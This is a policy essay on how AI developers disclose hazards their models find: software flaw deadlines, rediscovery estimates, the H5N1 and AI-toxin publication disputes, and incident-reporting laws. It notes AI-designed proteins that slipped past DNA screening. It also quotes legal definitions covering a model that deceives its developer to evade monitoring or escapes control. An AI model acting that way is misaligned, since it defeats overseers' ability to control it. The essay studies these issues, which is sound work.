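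Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) provide a better test in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports of flaws to vendors and normally published them after 45 days, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that collected public reports. They used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, to estimate the chance that a vendor that had not yet released a patch would do so at a given moment. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If a vendor had a 1% chance of patching on any given day, for example, an increase to 2.5% would cut the median wait from 69 days to 27.

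Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors were quicker than the rest. The results held in a second public data set. They cover what vendors did once a flaw was public. They therefore show that publicity prompts vendors to act, which a disclosure deadline depends on, but they don't measure the effect of the threat of publicity.

Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws from the study went unpatched and disputed the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. However, the plot doesn't account for differences between the flaws. If finders report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors patch those first, privately reported flaws will seem to get patched faster even if publicity helps.

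The other analysis, by Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute, covered 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, releasing attack code before a patch existed gave criminals a head start and did not make companies hurry. This is a good argument against publishing working attacks early, but weaker evidence against deadlines, because the sample leaves out flaws that vendors repaired before anyone could exploit them.

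Publishing a flaw before the vendor has patched it can hurt users. Project Zero used to argue that a few such disclosures made little difference, because anyone skilled enough to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could find flaws without help. AI has weakened that argument. Silvanovich now accepts that cutting the deadline all at once could expose users to attack while vendors are still improving their processes, so the team is shortening it in stages.

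### How often two people find the same flaw

Deadlines also matter because somebody else may find the flaw while the vendor is fixing it. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. One of them, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 flaws that their finders had kept secret, and checked which ones other people later made public. About 5.7% became public each year, and the average flaw lasted almost seven years.

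Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. In *Taking Stock*, they estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently at least twice within a year.

The two studies' samples differ enough to explain much of the gap. The flaws RAND studied belonged to skilled specialists who wanted them to stay secret, and the study could not count anyone else who found the same flaw and kept quiet. Herr and his colleagues studied products that thousands of people were searching for flaws, often hoping for a reward.

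If the rate is steady, the earlier formula for how long a secret survives converts these figures into the risk that the secret won't last until the deadline. The last two rows use invented rates.

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 20% (top of the range in *Taking Stock*) | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 90% | 17% | 43% |

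The rate of rediscovery may not be steady, though. For Android, Herr and his colleagues found that 20% of flaws had a second finder within 90 days and only slightly more within 120, partly because nobody reports a flaw once it has been fixed. People may also find the same flaw around the same time because they have all just started using the same new tool or technique. If so, the risk of rediscovery is highest in the first few weeks, and a widely released AI model would make this worse.

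Both studies predate AI that can search for flaws by itself, so their rates describe earlier conditions. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is rising as models improve and gives this as a reason for the company's shorter deadlines, but it does not give a rate. Anthropic could probably estimate one, since it knows which of its reports described flaws that somebody else had already reported.

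### Thousands of flaws at once

AI has made finding flaws much faster than checking or repairing them. Anthropic published these totals for open-source software on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates produced by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
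| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The security firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed, so false alarms are not the main problem at that stage. That 94% includes flaws that others had already reported and some that maintainers won't repair. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for the raw findings. About 28,000 candidates had gone neither to a security firm nor directly to maintainers. Earlier, when there were 23,019 candidates, the security company VulnCheck said more than 21,000 remained and expected other researchers using AI to find many of the same flaws before Anthropic could report them.

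On 2 November, 4,458 reported flaws had no patch that Anthropic knew of. If they all stayed unpatched for another 90 days, other people would find about 64 of them at RAND's rate, or about 700 if each flaw had a 50% chance of being found within a year.

Silvanovich writes that Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it once found a few a year.

The maintainers' difficulties have changed over the year. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program for transferring data that has many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), he recalls how people used AI to invent flaws, complete with fake crashes, in the hope of a reward. He stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026. Later the reports came back in large numbers, but most were now good. They were often duplicates, because several people had run the same tools, and reporters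 often mistook an ordinary bug for a security flaw.

Stenberg says each report takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer because he can't dismiss them at a glance. Once he has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick. This partly contradicts the title of Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026), though their pilot project at GitHub and Microsoft also assessed findings, reducing thousands of raw ones to 99 checked reports for six projects. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar programme, in which engineers check findings before sending them and help to write the patches. Checking is badly needed on the largest projects, whose maintainers named burnout as their top concern in a Linux Foundation survey reported in Zorz's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026).

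In 2024, researchers found several bugs in PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites, but nobody could exploit them, so nobody repaired them. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that a team at the security company Calif then used AI to build working attacks and privately warned the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. OpenAI also took part in the research and the warnings.

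On 20 October 2026 PHP's maintainers told users to prepare for an urgent update, and they released it the next day. Scribner's *Black October* (2026) reports that governments and companies took websites offline in the meantime. Attackers started within hours of the release, which left users almost no time to install the update. Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) describes the flaws as already exploited, but a security firm quoted in Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (2026) had seen attempts with AI-written tools but no successes. Whittaker concludes that users largely averted a wave of mass hacking. Coordinated disclosure can therefore still work for a severe flaw if everyone treats it as an emergency, but nobody can do that for 5,000 flaws.

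### Restricting the model and sealing the findings

A developer can also give defenders more time by limiting who can use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in spring 2026, so that its partners in Project Glasswing could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Limiting access makes the developer's own customers less likely to rediscover the flaws, but the benefit lasts only until rivals have equally capable models.

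Glasswing originally banned partners from sharing findings outside the programme, which was awkward if the flaw was in somebody else's software. According to Quartz (2026), the terms that replaced the ban in May let partners share findings, tools and code, as long as they followed responsible disclosure practice. A confidentiality agreement for a tool that finds flaws needs an exception that lets its users warn the people who can fix them.

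While a flaw stays private, its finder may worry about losing credit for it. Hashes like those in Anthropic's ledger can prove priority without revealing the flaw, because nobody can practically recover a document from its hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different hash.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the company hashes a file for each finding. The file contains the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a second hash of the attack code. If the file held only a project's name and a type of flaw, an outsider could hash every likely combination until one matched.

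An entry's date is less secure than its content. Anthropic takes the date from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the company calculated or listed the hash. A sceptic would need an independently saved copy of the list to prove when an entry appeared. A hash also can't prove that an AI made the discovery. It does allow credit without early publication, which in the developer's sum gives R without a public warning to attackers. The list may also give a plaintiff evidence, since it helps to show when the company knew of a flaw.

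Google has tried revealing a little more. In July 2025 Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would name the product and the vendor about a week after reporting a flaw, but give no technical details, so companies that build products on the affected software would know that a patch is coming. Google's AI bug finder, Big Sleep, joined the trial. Project Zero's earlier argument that such a notice is of little use to attackers, because all complex software has flaws, is less convincing now. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks, which makes quick patches more important than long periods of secrecy.

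### What the law protects and what it leaves open

American law tolerates most security research but gives researchers few firm rights. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. Studying a copy of a program on one's own machine usually doesn't break that law, but testing a flaw in that program on a hospital's live server may. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Act just by misusing information they are allowed to see. This helps researchers who have permission to use a system but not those who break in.

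In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Act for good-faith security research, meaning work that aims to find or correct a flaw, avoids harm and uses the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and the department can withdraw it. It also doesn't stop private lawsuits, which the Act allows when the victim's losses reach $5,000 in a year.

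This policy is hard to apply to AI agents. A researcher can decide to stop before entering somebody else's network, but an agent may go in without anyone at the company knowing. The Act requires intentional access, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent acts. A developer would have a stronger claim to good faith if it had confined its agents to copies of the software.

Copyright law is another obstacle. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 bans breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The Librarian of Congress exempts good-faith security research but must reconsider the exemption every three years. The exemption doesn't cover supplying others with tools to break the locks. Many software licences also forbid reverse engineering, so a vendor may be able to sue researchers who do it for breach of contract.

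These rules are much less of a problem for open-source software, whose licences let anyone study the code. Anthropic limits its search to open-source programs and to closed ones that it has authorization to test. Easy access to the code would be reason enough to start with open-source software, and legal risk is another reason. As a result, many of the reports go to volunteer maintainers, while some of the richest software companies can refuse to let outsiders examine their programs.

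Many companies promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, but a flaw in a shared library can affect thousands of companies. The rules can also be strict. Anthropic asks people who find flaws in its own systems not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. When Anthropic's models find a flaw in a vendor's software, Anthropic doesn't let the vendor block publication this way.

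Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required software manufacturers to send an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component it uses, including an open-source one, must also tell whoever maintains the component.

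The Act gives AI developers a fairly weak incentive to disclose flaws. The current duty covers only flaws that attackers are already using, and only in the manufacturer's own products. A developer that finds a flaw in somebody else's software may report it but doesn't have to. In 2023, while the law was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned that a government collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers and tempt intelligence services. The final version lets the national team delay passing a report on to other countries for good security reasons. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws also keeps the collection small, but it leaves out nearly everything that AI models find before attackers do.

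### Find A in the queue

Suppose Find A is severe, nobody is exploiting it yet, and the library's volunteer maintainers need at least 90 days to patch it.

| Policy applied to Find A | Details become public | Days without a patch after that |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, reported in 2026 | Day 135, after the patch | 0 |
| Anthropic, reported in 2027 | Day 30, or 44 with an extension | 60, or 46 |
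| Project Zero now | Day 90, with the patch | 0 |
| Project Zero from February 2027 | Day 60 | 30 |
| Project Zero from January 2028 | Day 30 | 60 |
| OpenAI | No fixed day | 0, unless it publishes without consent |

Shorter deadlines make sense if they cause maintainers to patch faster. A company can move engineers from other work, and AI can help write the patch. But volunteers who already spend their evenings maintaining a software library can't do much more under the threat of publicity, and they have no customers to lose. Anthropic says it will agree to longer timetables for some flaws that are hard to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure.

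Find A may also have to wait behind other reports. Suppose two volunteers each have ten hours a week, and each report takes eight hours to assess and repair. Together they can handle two and a half reports a week. If five arrive each week, the backlog grows by two and a half, so a report that arrives in week ten waits about ten weeks. New reports start to miss a 90-day deadline after 13 weeks, and a 30-day deadline after little more than four.

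The maintainers can't just deal with Find A first, because they don't know which report matters most until they have assessed them, and the finder's own rating may be wrong. If the developer halved the work to four hours by sending better evidence and a tested patch, the volunteers could keep up, but they would fall behind again if a second developer ran a similar model on the same library.

The developer can now publish on the deadline and expose the library's users. It can also keep postponing publication, but then maintainers will stop believing its deadlines. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not published some severe flaws that were more than 90 days old, and gave the maintainers another 30 days.

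The developer can instead send fewer reports. Anthropic tries to agree on a manageable pace with maintainers before sending a project a large number of findings. This is considerate, but no deadline applies until the developer reports a flaw. The developer could hold Find A for a year without breaking any policy, and users of the affected software would be no safer than if it had chosen to keep the flaw secret.

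Silvanovich reports two further worries among vendors. Strict deadlines may lead them to repair flaws that have a deadline before more dangerous flaws that don't, and vendors that can't meet a deadline may give up trying.

Extra money and staff would help more than a shorter deadline. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written after the PHP emergency, argues that companies that depend on open-source software should contribute both. More than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an open letter calling on leading AI developers to give defenders "significant funding, training, and hands-on support". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* notes that the letter contains no commitments, deadlines or specific investments.

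## Publication of methods that have no ready fix

A disclosure deadline is useful because it pushes someone to finish a repair. When nobody can make a repair, publishing on day 90 helps attackers as much as publishing on day one. Find B, the fictional biological technique, has no vendor, no maintainers and no update that would protect the people at risk, so its developer has to work out whether publication would help defenders at all.

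### When publication helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. The company called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Its critics also drew on software security to argue that secrecy was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) objected in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that such arguments rely on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere. They set out the conditions under which publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers.

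Publishing a discovery adds little to attackers' power if they would have found it themselves or heard it from other attackers, or if they can't use it, for example because it takes rare skills or costly equipment. The people who gain most are therefore skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. AI models that explain technical papers bring less skilled people into this group. Models that can repeat the discovery shrink the group, because their users no longer need the paper.

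Publishing a dangerous discovery helps defenders if they didn't already know about the danger, if more people then work on a solution, and if a good solution exists that can reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast them with viruses such as HIV, for which there was no vaccine, and with a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze published that method in 2003, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, because knowing how to design a centrifuge doesn't help people build better bunkers.

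A simple formula, which is not theirs, captures much of this. Let H be the harm attackers would do if they had the knowledge and nobody had a defence, a the chance that they get the knowledge, and d the share of the harm that defences prevent. The expected harm is

H × a × (1 − d)

The figures in the table are invented.

| Case | a | d | Expected harm as a share of H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find A, kept secret | 50% | 0% | 50% |
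| Find A, published after a patch | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Find B, kept secret | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Find B, published | 50% | 20% | 40% |

Publication cuts the expected harm from Find A by four-fifths but quadruples it for Find B. Publishing Find B would be safer only if defences prevented more than 80% of the harm. But if attackers already had a 50% chance of getting the technique on their own, even a weak defence would make publishing it safer.

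Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want everyone in the field to make, and reject the common excuse that publishing is harmless because another team will soon publish the same thing. Their test leaves out benefits unrelated to security, such as new medicines, so a paper that fails it may still be worth publishing. They tentatively conclude, from comparing examples and without measuring anything, that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

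### The dispute over H5N1 influenza

Virologists had already argued over a hazard with no ready fix. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, sent a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent one to *Nature*. The US government had paid for both studies.

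The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that American officials asked for the review, while *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* attributes the request to the journals' editors. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. Approved researchers would still get the full versions. The board thought the possible benefits for vaccines and for monitoring birds did not justify the risk of misuse.

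Fouchier wanted full publication. He argued, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, that countries with infected birds needed to know which mutations to look for so they could stamp out an outbreak at once. He also thought terrorists had much easier options than copying his experiment.

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause such research for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the advisory board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its position, backing publication of Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers came out in full by the end of June.

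The reversal only partly supports the case for openness, because the board had new facts. Fouchier had explained that ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die of it. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to send the full details only to scientists who needed them, so the board had to choose between full publication and a paper without those details, which few people could use.

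The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus MC, challenged the requirement, but a Dutch court upheld it in 2013, finding that the exemption for basic research didn't apply because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set that judgment aside in 2015 without settling whether he had needed a licence.

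| Who took part | Source of authority | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advisory board | A mandate to advise the US government | Recommend |
| US government | Its role as funder | Request cuts and attach conditions to grants |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Editorial freedom | Publish, cut or refuse the papers |
| Dutch government | EU export rules | Refuse a licence |
| World Health Organization | None over publication | Recommend |

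Epstein notes that the board had no legal authority to control publication or order changes. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research once the scientists had submitted them to a journal. Only the Dutch government used a legal power to require permission before the paper could leave the country, and it granted that permission.

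A privately funded AI developer would be freer than either scientist. It has no grant to lose and can post a finding on its own website without going through a journal.

### US policy on dual-use biological research

The dispute showed that the United States had no general policy on such research. Over the next decade the government wrote several, all of which worked through research funding, and in 2024 it merged them into the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*. The policy required extra review and a plan for reducing the risk for federally funded research that might create a more dangerous pathogen. For AI models that could help design such a pathogen, it only encouraged institutions to weigh the risks and consider how to share the results responsibly.

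The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which required officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also required a strategy within 180 days for dangerous research done without federal money, and a proposal for new legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers.

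The replacement took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways, such as by helping it spread more easily, and that could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review work that might fall into this category. Federally funded scientists who find that their research may have entered this category must stop and tell officials within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

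According to a footnote in the July policy, stopping all such research would take a new law. The policy leaves privately funded work to an interagency group that "will" explore what to do, although the strategy was due more than eight months earlier. Even the funding rules were incomplete in late November. The National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, was keeping flagged projects on hold until it had its own procedures. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed those procedures as pending.

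How far all this reaches a private AI developer depends on where the work happens and who else takes part.

- A developer that pays for its own research and works only on computers is outside the policy's binding rules. Even for federally funded scientists, purely computational research is not prohibited unless it involves a listed foreign country, institution or person. The exemption expressly includes using software to design new biological agents.
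- A developer that hires a university laboratory may bring the work partly within the policy. An institution that receives federal life sciences money must report dangerous research to its main funding agency every year, whoever paid for it. The agency treats these reports as confidential business information where appropriate.
- A developer that does its own laboratory work without federal money is "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. If it doesn't, it may become ineligible for federal funding and contracts. AI companies that sell to the government have some reason to take that seriously.

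The policy has even less force over publication. It suggests that journals consider stricter review of risky manuscripts, and it tells federally funded institutions not to release information that would compromise national security. The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) says in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy is not meant to impede publishing basic or applied research. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology, which replaces the 2024 advice on AI models. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the administration alluded to the risks of AI but did not ban its use in hazardous projects.

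So this policy would neither stop the developer of Find B from publishing it nor require the developer to tell anyone about it.

### Two warnings from AI research

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Urbina and Ekins worked for a small American company whose AI model proposed new drugs. To prepare for a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they had the model propose toxic molecules. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 that passed their threshold. Some were known nerve agents absent from its training data, and the model predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than those agents.

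Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so the 40,000 are predictions, and turning a toxic molecule into a usable weapon would take much more work. The researchers announced the result but withheld the molecules. They had no vendor to warn in private, because the weakness was not in a particular product. Any company with similar software and data could have repeated the experiment, and could have learned this from the paper. The paper was valuable because it alerted drug companies and arms control officials who, like the researchers, had given the problem little thought.

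A Microsoft team found a hazard that other people could partly fix. Companies that make DNA to order use software to flag sequences that might help customers cause harm. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann wondered whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of toxic proteins that would get past the software. Microsoft dates the discovery to about two years before the paper describing it came out in October 2025.

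In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues worked entirely on computers to test four screening tools on more than 70,000 AI-designed variants of 72 harmful proteins. *Made-to-order bioweapons?*, a news story about the paper, reports that one tool missed more than 75% of the potential toxins. The team then helped the companies improve their software, after which the tools caught, on average, about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to function like the originals. The companies had the improved software before the weakness became public.

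The order of events was the same as in coordinated disclosure, but the process took about two years instead of the usual 90 days. The improved screening still missed about 3% of the variants most likely to work. That figure depends on software to judge which variants would work, and later design tools may produce sequences on which the screening has not been tested.

Before publication, the researchers asked others how much to reveal. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some wanted everything public so that other scientists could reproduce the work, while others urged restraint. The researchers settled on managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the sensitive data and methods in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Experts check who is requesting access and why, and approved applicants sign an agreement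 on how they will use the material. *Science* accepted this arrangement and published the paper with some details withheld. The advisory board had wanted a similar arrangement in 2012, but no organisation was ready to run it.

Microsoft could send a fix to the companies that sell DNA because there are relatively few of them. Shevlane and Dafoe call this advantage centralisation, meaning that a few organisations can protect everyone else. It works only if all of those organisations use the fix, which American law doesn't yet require.

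In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening of DNA orders. On 5 November the White House issued a policy that will require federally funded researchers to buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that private customers can still buy from uncertified suppliers. Suppliers that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and responsible firms have to compete with them. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier.

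### The arguments for restriction and openness

Publication can't be undone, so a developer that is unsure whether to publish has a reason to wait. Restricting publication also guards against a decision by whichever developer is most optimistic about the effects. Suppose that five developers find the same technique, that publishing it would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Developers could reduce it by consulting one another or a shared panel before they publish, but they would have to reveal the technique to do so.

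Supporters of openness reply that nobody can check a result they can't see. This matters a lot for AI discoveries, because a model may predict a hazard that laboratory tests don't confirm. If the developer withholds the method, officials may spend years preparing for something that doesn't work. Peer reviewers can read the restricted material in confidence, but a handful of them will miss errors that hundreds of later readers would have caught.

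A dangerous discovery can also be valuable as a warning. Fouchier said that respected virologists had believed H5N1 could never spread through the air between mammals, and his experiment showed they were wrong. A government can start preparing for an airborne strain without knowing how to make one, but the people who monitor birds need the list of mutations. The list helps them only where somebody regularly tests the birds and can act on the results.

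These arguments support different amounts of disclosure. An announcement is often enough to warn people, and a few qualified laboratories with managed access can replicate a result. The best argument for full publication is that the developer doesn't know who will think of a defence. A committee can vet people who apply for access, but the scientist who could devise a defence may work in another field and never learn that access is available. This argument is strong when defences are cheap and many people could invent one. It is weaker for a technique whose only defence is a new vaccine, because few organisations can make one and the developer can identify them.

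Managed access also has weaknesses. If 20 laboratories receive the details and each has a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. A signed agreement lets IBBIS or the developer take action against whoever leaked the details, but it can't make them secret again. If the committee approves mainly people from famous universities in rich countries, it may also exclude health officials in the places where an outbreak is most likely to start.

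### Find B and the six options

The next table applies the harm formula to each of the developer's options, with H set at $250 million so that full publication causes the $100 million of expected harm assumed earlier. U is the developer's own total. Its values for silence, announcement and full publication come from earlier examples. The other three are guesses, based on the assumption that private disclosure brings little publicity and gives away some secrets. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

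| Option | a | d | Expected harm | U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | 10% | 0% | 25 | 4 |
| Private notice to government | 11% | 20% | 22 | 3 |
| Private notice to DNA suppliers | 12% | 30% | 21 | 3 |
| Managed access | 14% | 50% | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Announcement without the method | 20% | 10% | 45 | 6 |
| Full publication | 50% | 20% | 100 | 5 |

The developer gains most from the two public options, which are the most dangerous. Managed access is the safest option, but it leaves the developer half a million dollars worse off than silence. Small changes to the guesses would reorder the three private options, but the developer's interests would still conflict with safety as long as publicity is worth several million dollars and the developer pays for almost none of the harm.

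Telling the government is less awkward for Find B than for a weakness in encryption, because the NSA has an official use for broken codes, whereas the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological weapons. The government can also pay for vaccines that no company would develop on its own. Telling the DNA suppliers helps only if the technique requires someone to order DNA that screening software could recognise. If it doesn't, d for that option falls to zero, and telling the suppliers only adds to the number of people who might leak the technique.

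Managed access may also require export licences for laboratories abroad, which would reduce U further for the option that already needs the most staff.

Publicity could make managed access more attractive. Suppose a leading journal publishes an outline of Find B and leaves the details with an organisation such as IBBIS. If this adds publicity worth $4 million and legal and political risk of $0.5 million, U rises to 7, higher than for any other option. The outline would also alert attackers. If it raised a to 20%, the expected harm would be $25 million, the same as under silence and much less than under an announcement without managed access. Journals therefore have some influence over a developer, but only if it wants scientific credit and not just headlines.

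The right choice also changes when the developer releases the model that found the technique. If customers or rivals can then rediscover it easily, *a* might rise to 50% whatever the developer does. Expected harm would then be $125 million under silence, which is more than under full publication, and $62.5 million under managed access. Before the release, a developer that plans to keep Find B quiet would have to make sure the model won't explain it to customers and give the people working on defences enough time to prepare.

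## Duties to report and protection for employees who speak

A developer that keeps Find B from the public may still have to tell a regulator about the model that found it. California and the European Union already have reporting laws for the makers of the most powerful AI models, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws require reports on incidents and on the risks of a model, but not on a discovery as such.

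### What the laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and it adds duties for "large" developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Somebody steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and death or injury results.
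2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results.
4. The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

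New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published on the New York State Senate's website, copies California's definitions almost word for word.

The EU's AI Act uses a different test. It covers general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must report any serious incident, defined as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death, a breach of fundamental rights, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them. A voluntary code of practice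 fills in the details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused.

| | California | New York | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to police or another suitable authority | The same | No separate deadline |
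| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets |

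In both states, the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. These developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, normally every three months, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Under the EU code, signatories give the AI Office a fuller report on a model's risks before releasing it.

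When developers publish documents under the state laws, they can redact them to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a technique is both valuable and dangerous, they can therefore redact it on two grounds, trade secrecy and public safety.

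The public also learns little from the incident reports. California will publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) lets the state share reports with other government bodies without making them public, and California has a similar power. Of the developer's six options, these laws require private notice to government but not publication.

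### Whether Find A or Find B would count

Find A would not trigger an incident report under any of the three laws, because nobody has been hurt and the model worked as intended when it found the flaw.

Find A probably isn't a catastrophic risk under the state laws either. The definition requires the model itself to carry out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so it doesn't cover a criminal who exploits the flaw by hand, even though a flaw in a widely used library could let criminals do more than $1 billion of damage. The same reading excludes the weaknesses in cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, whatever a human codebreaker could do with them.

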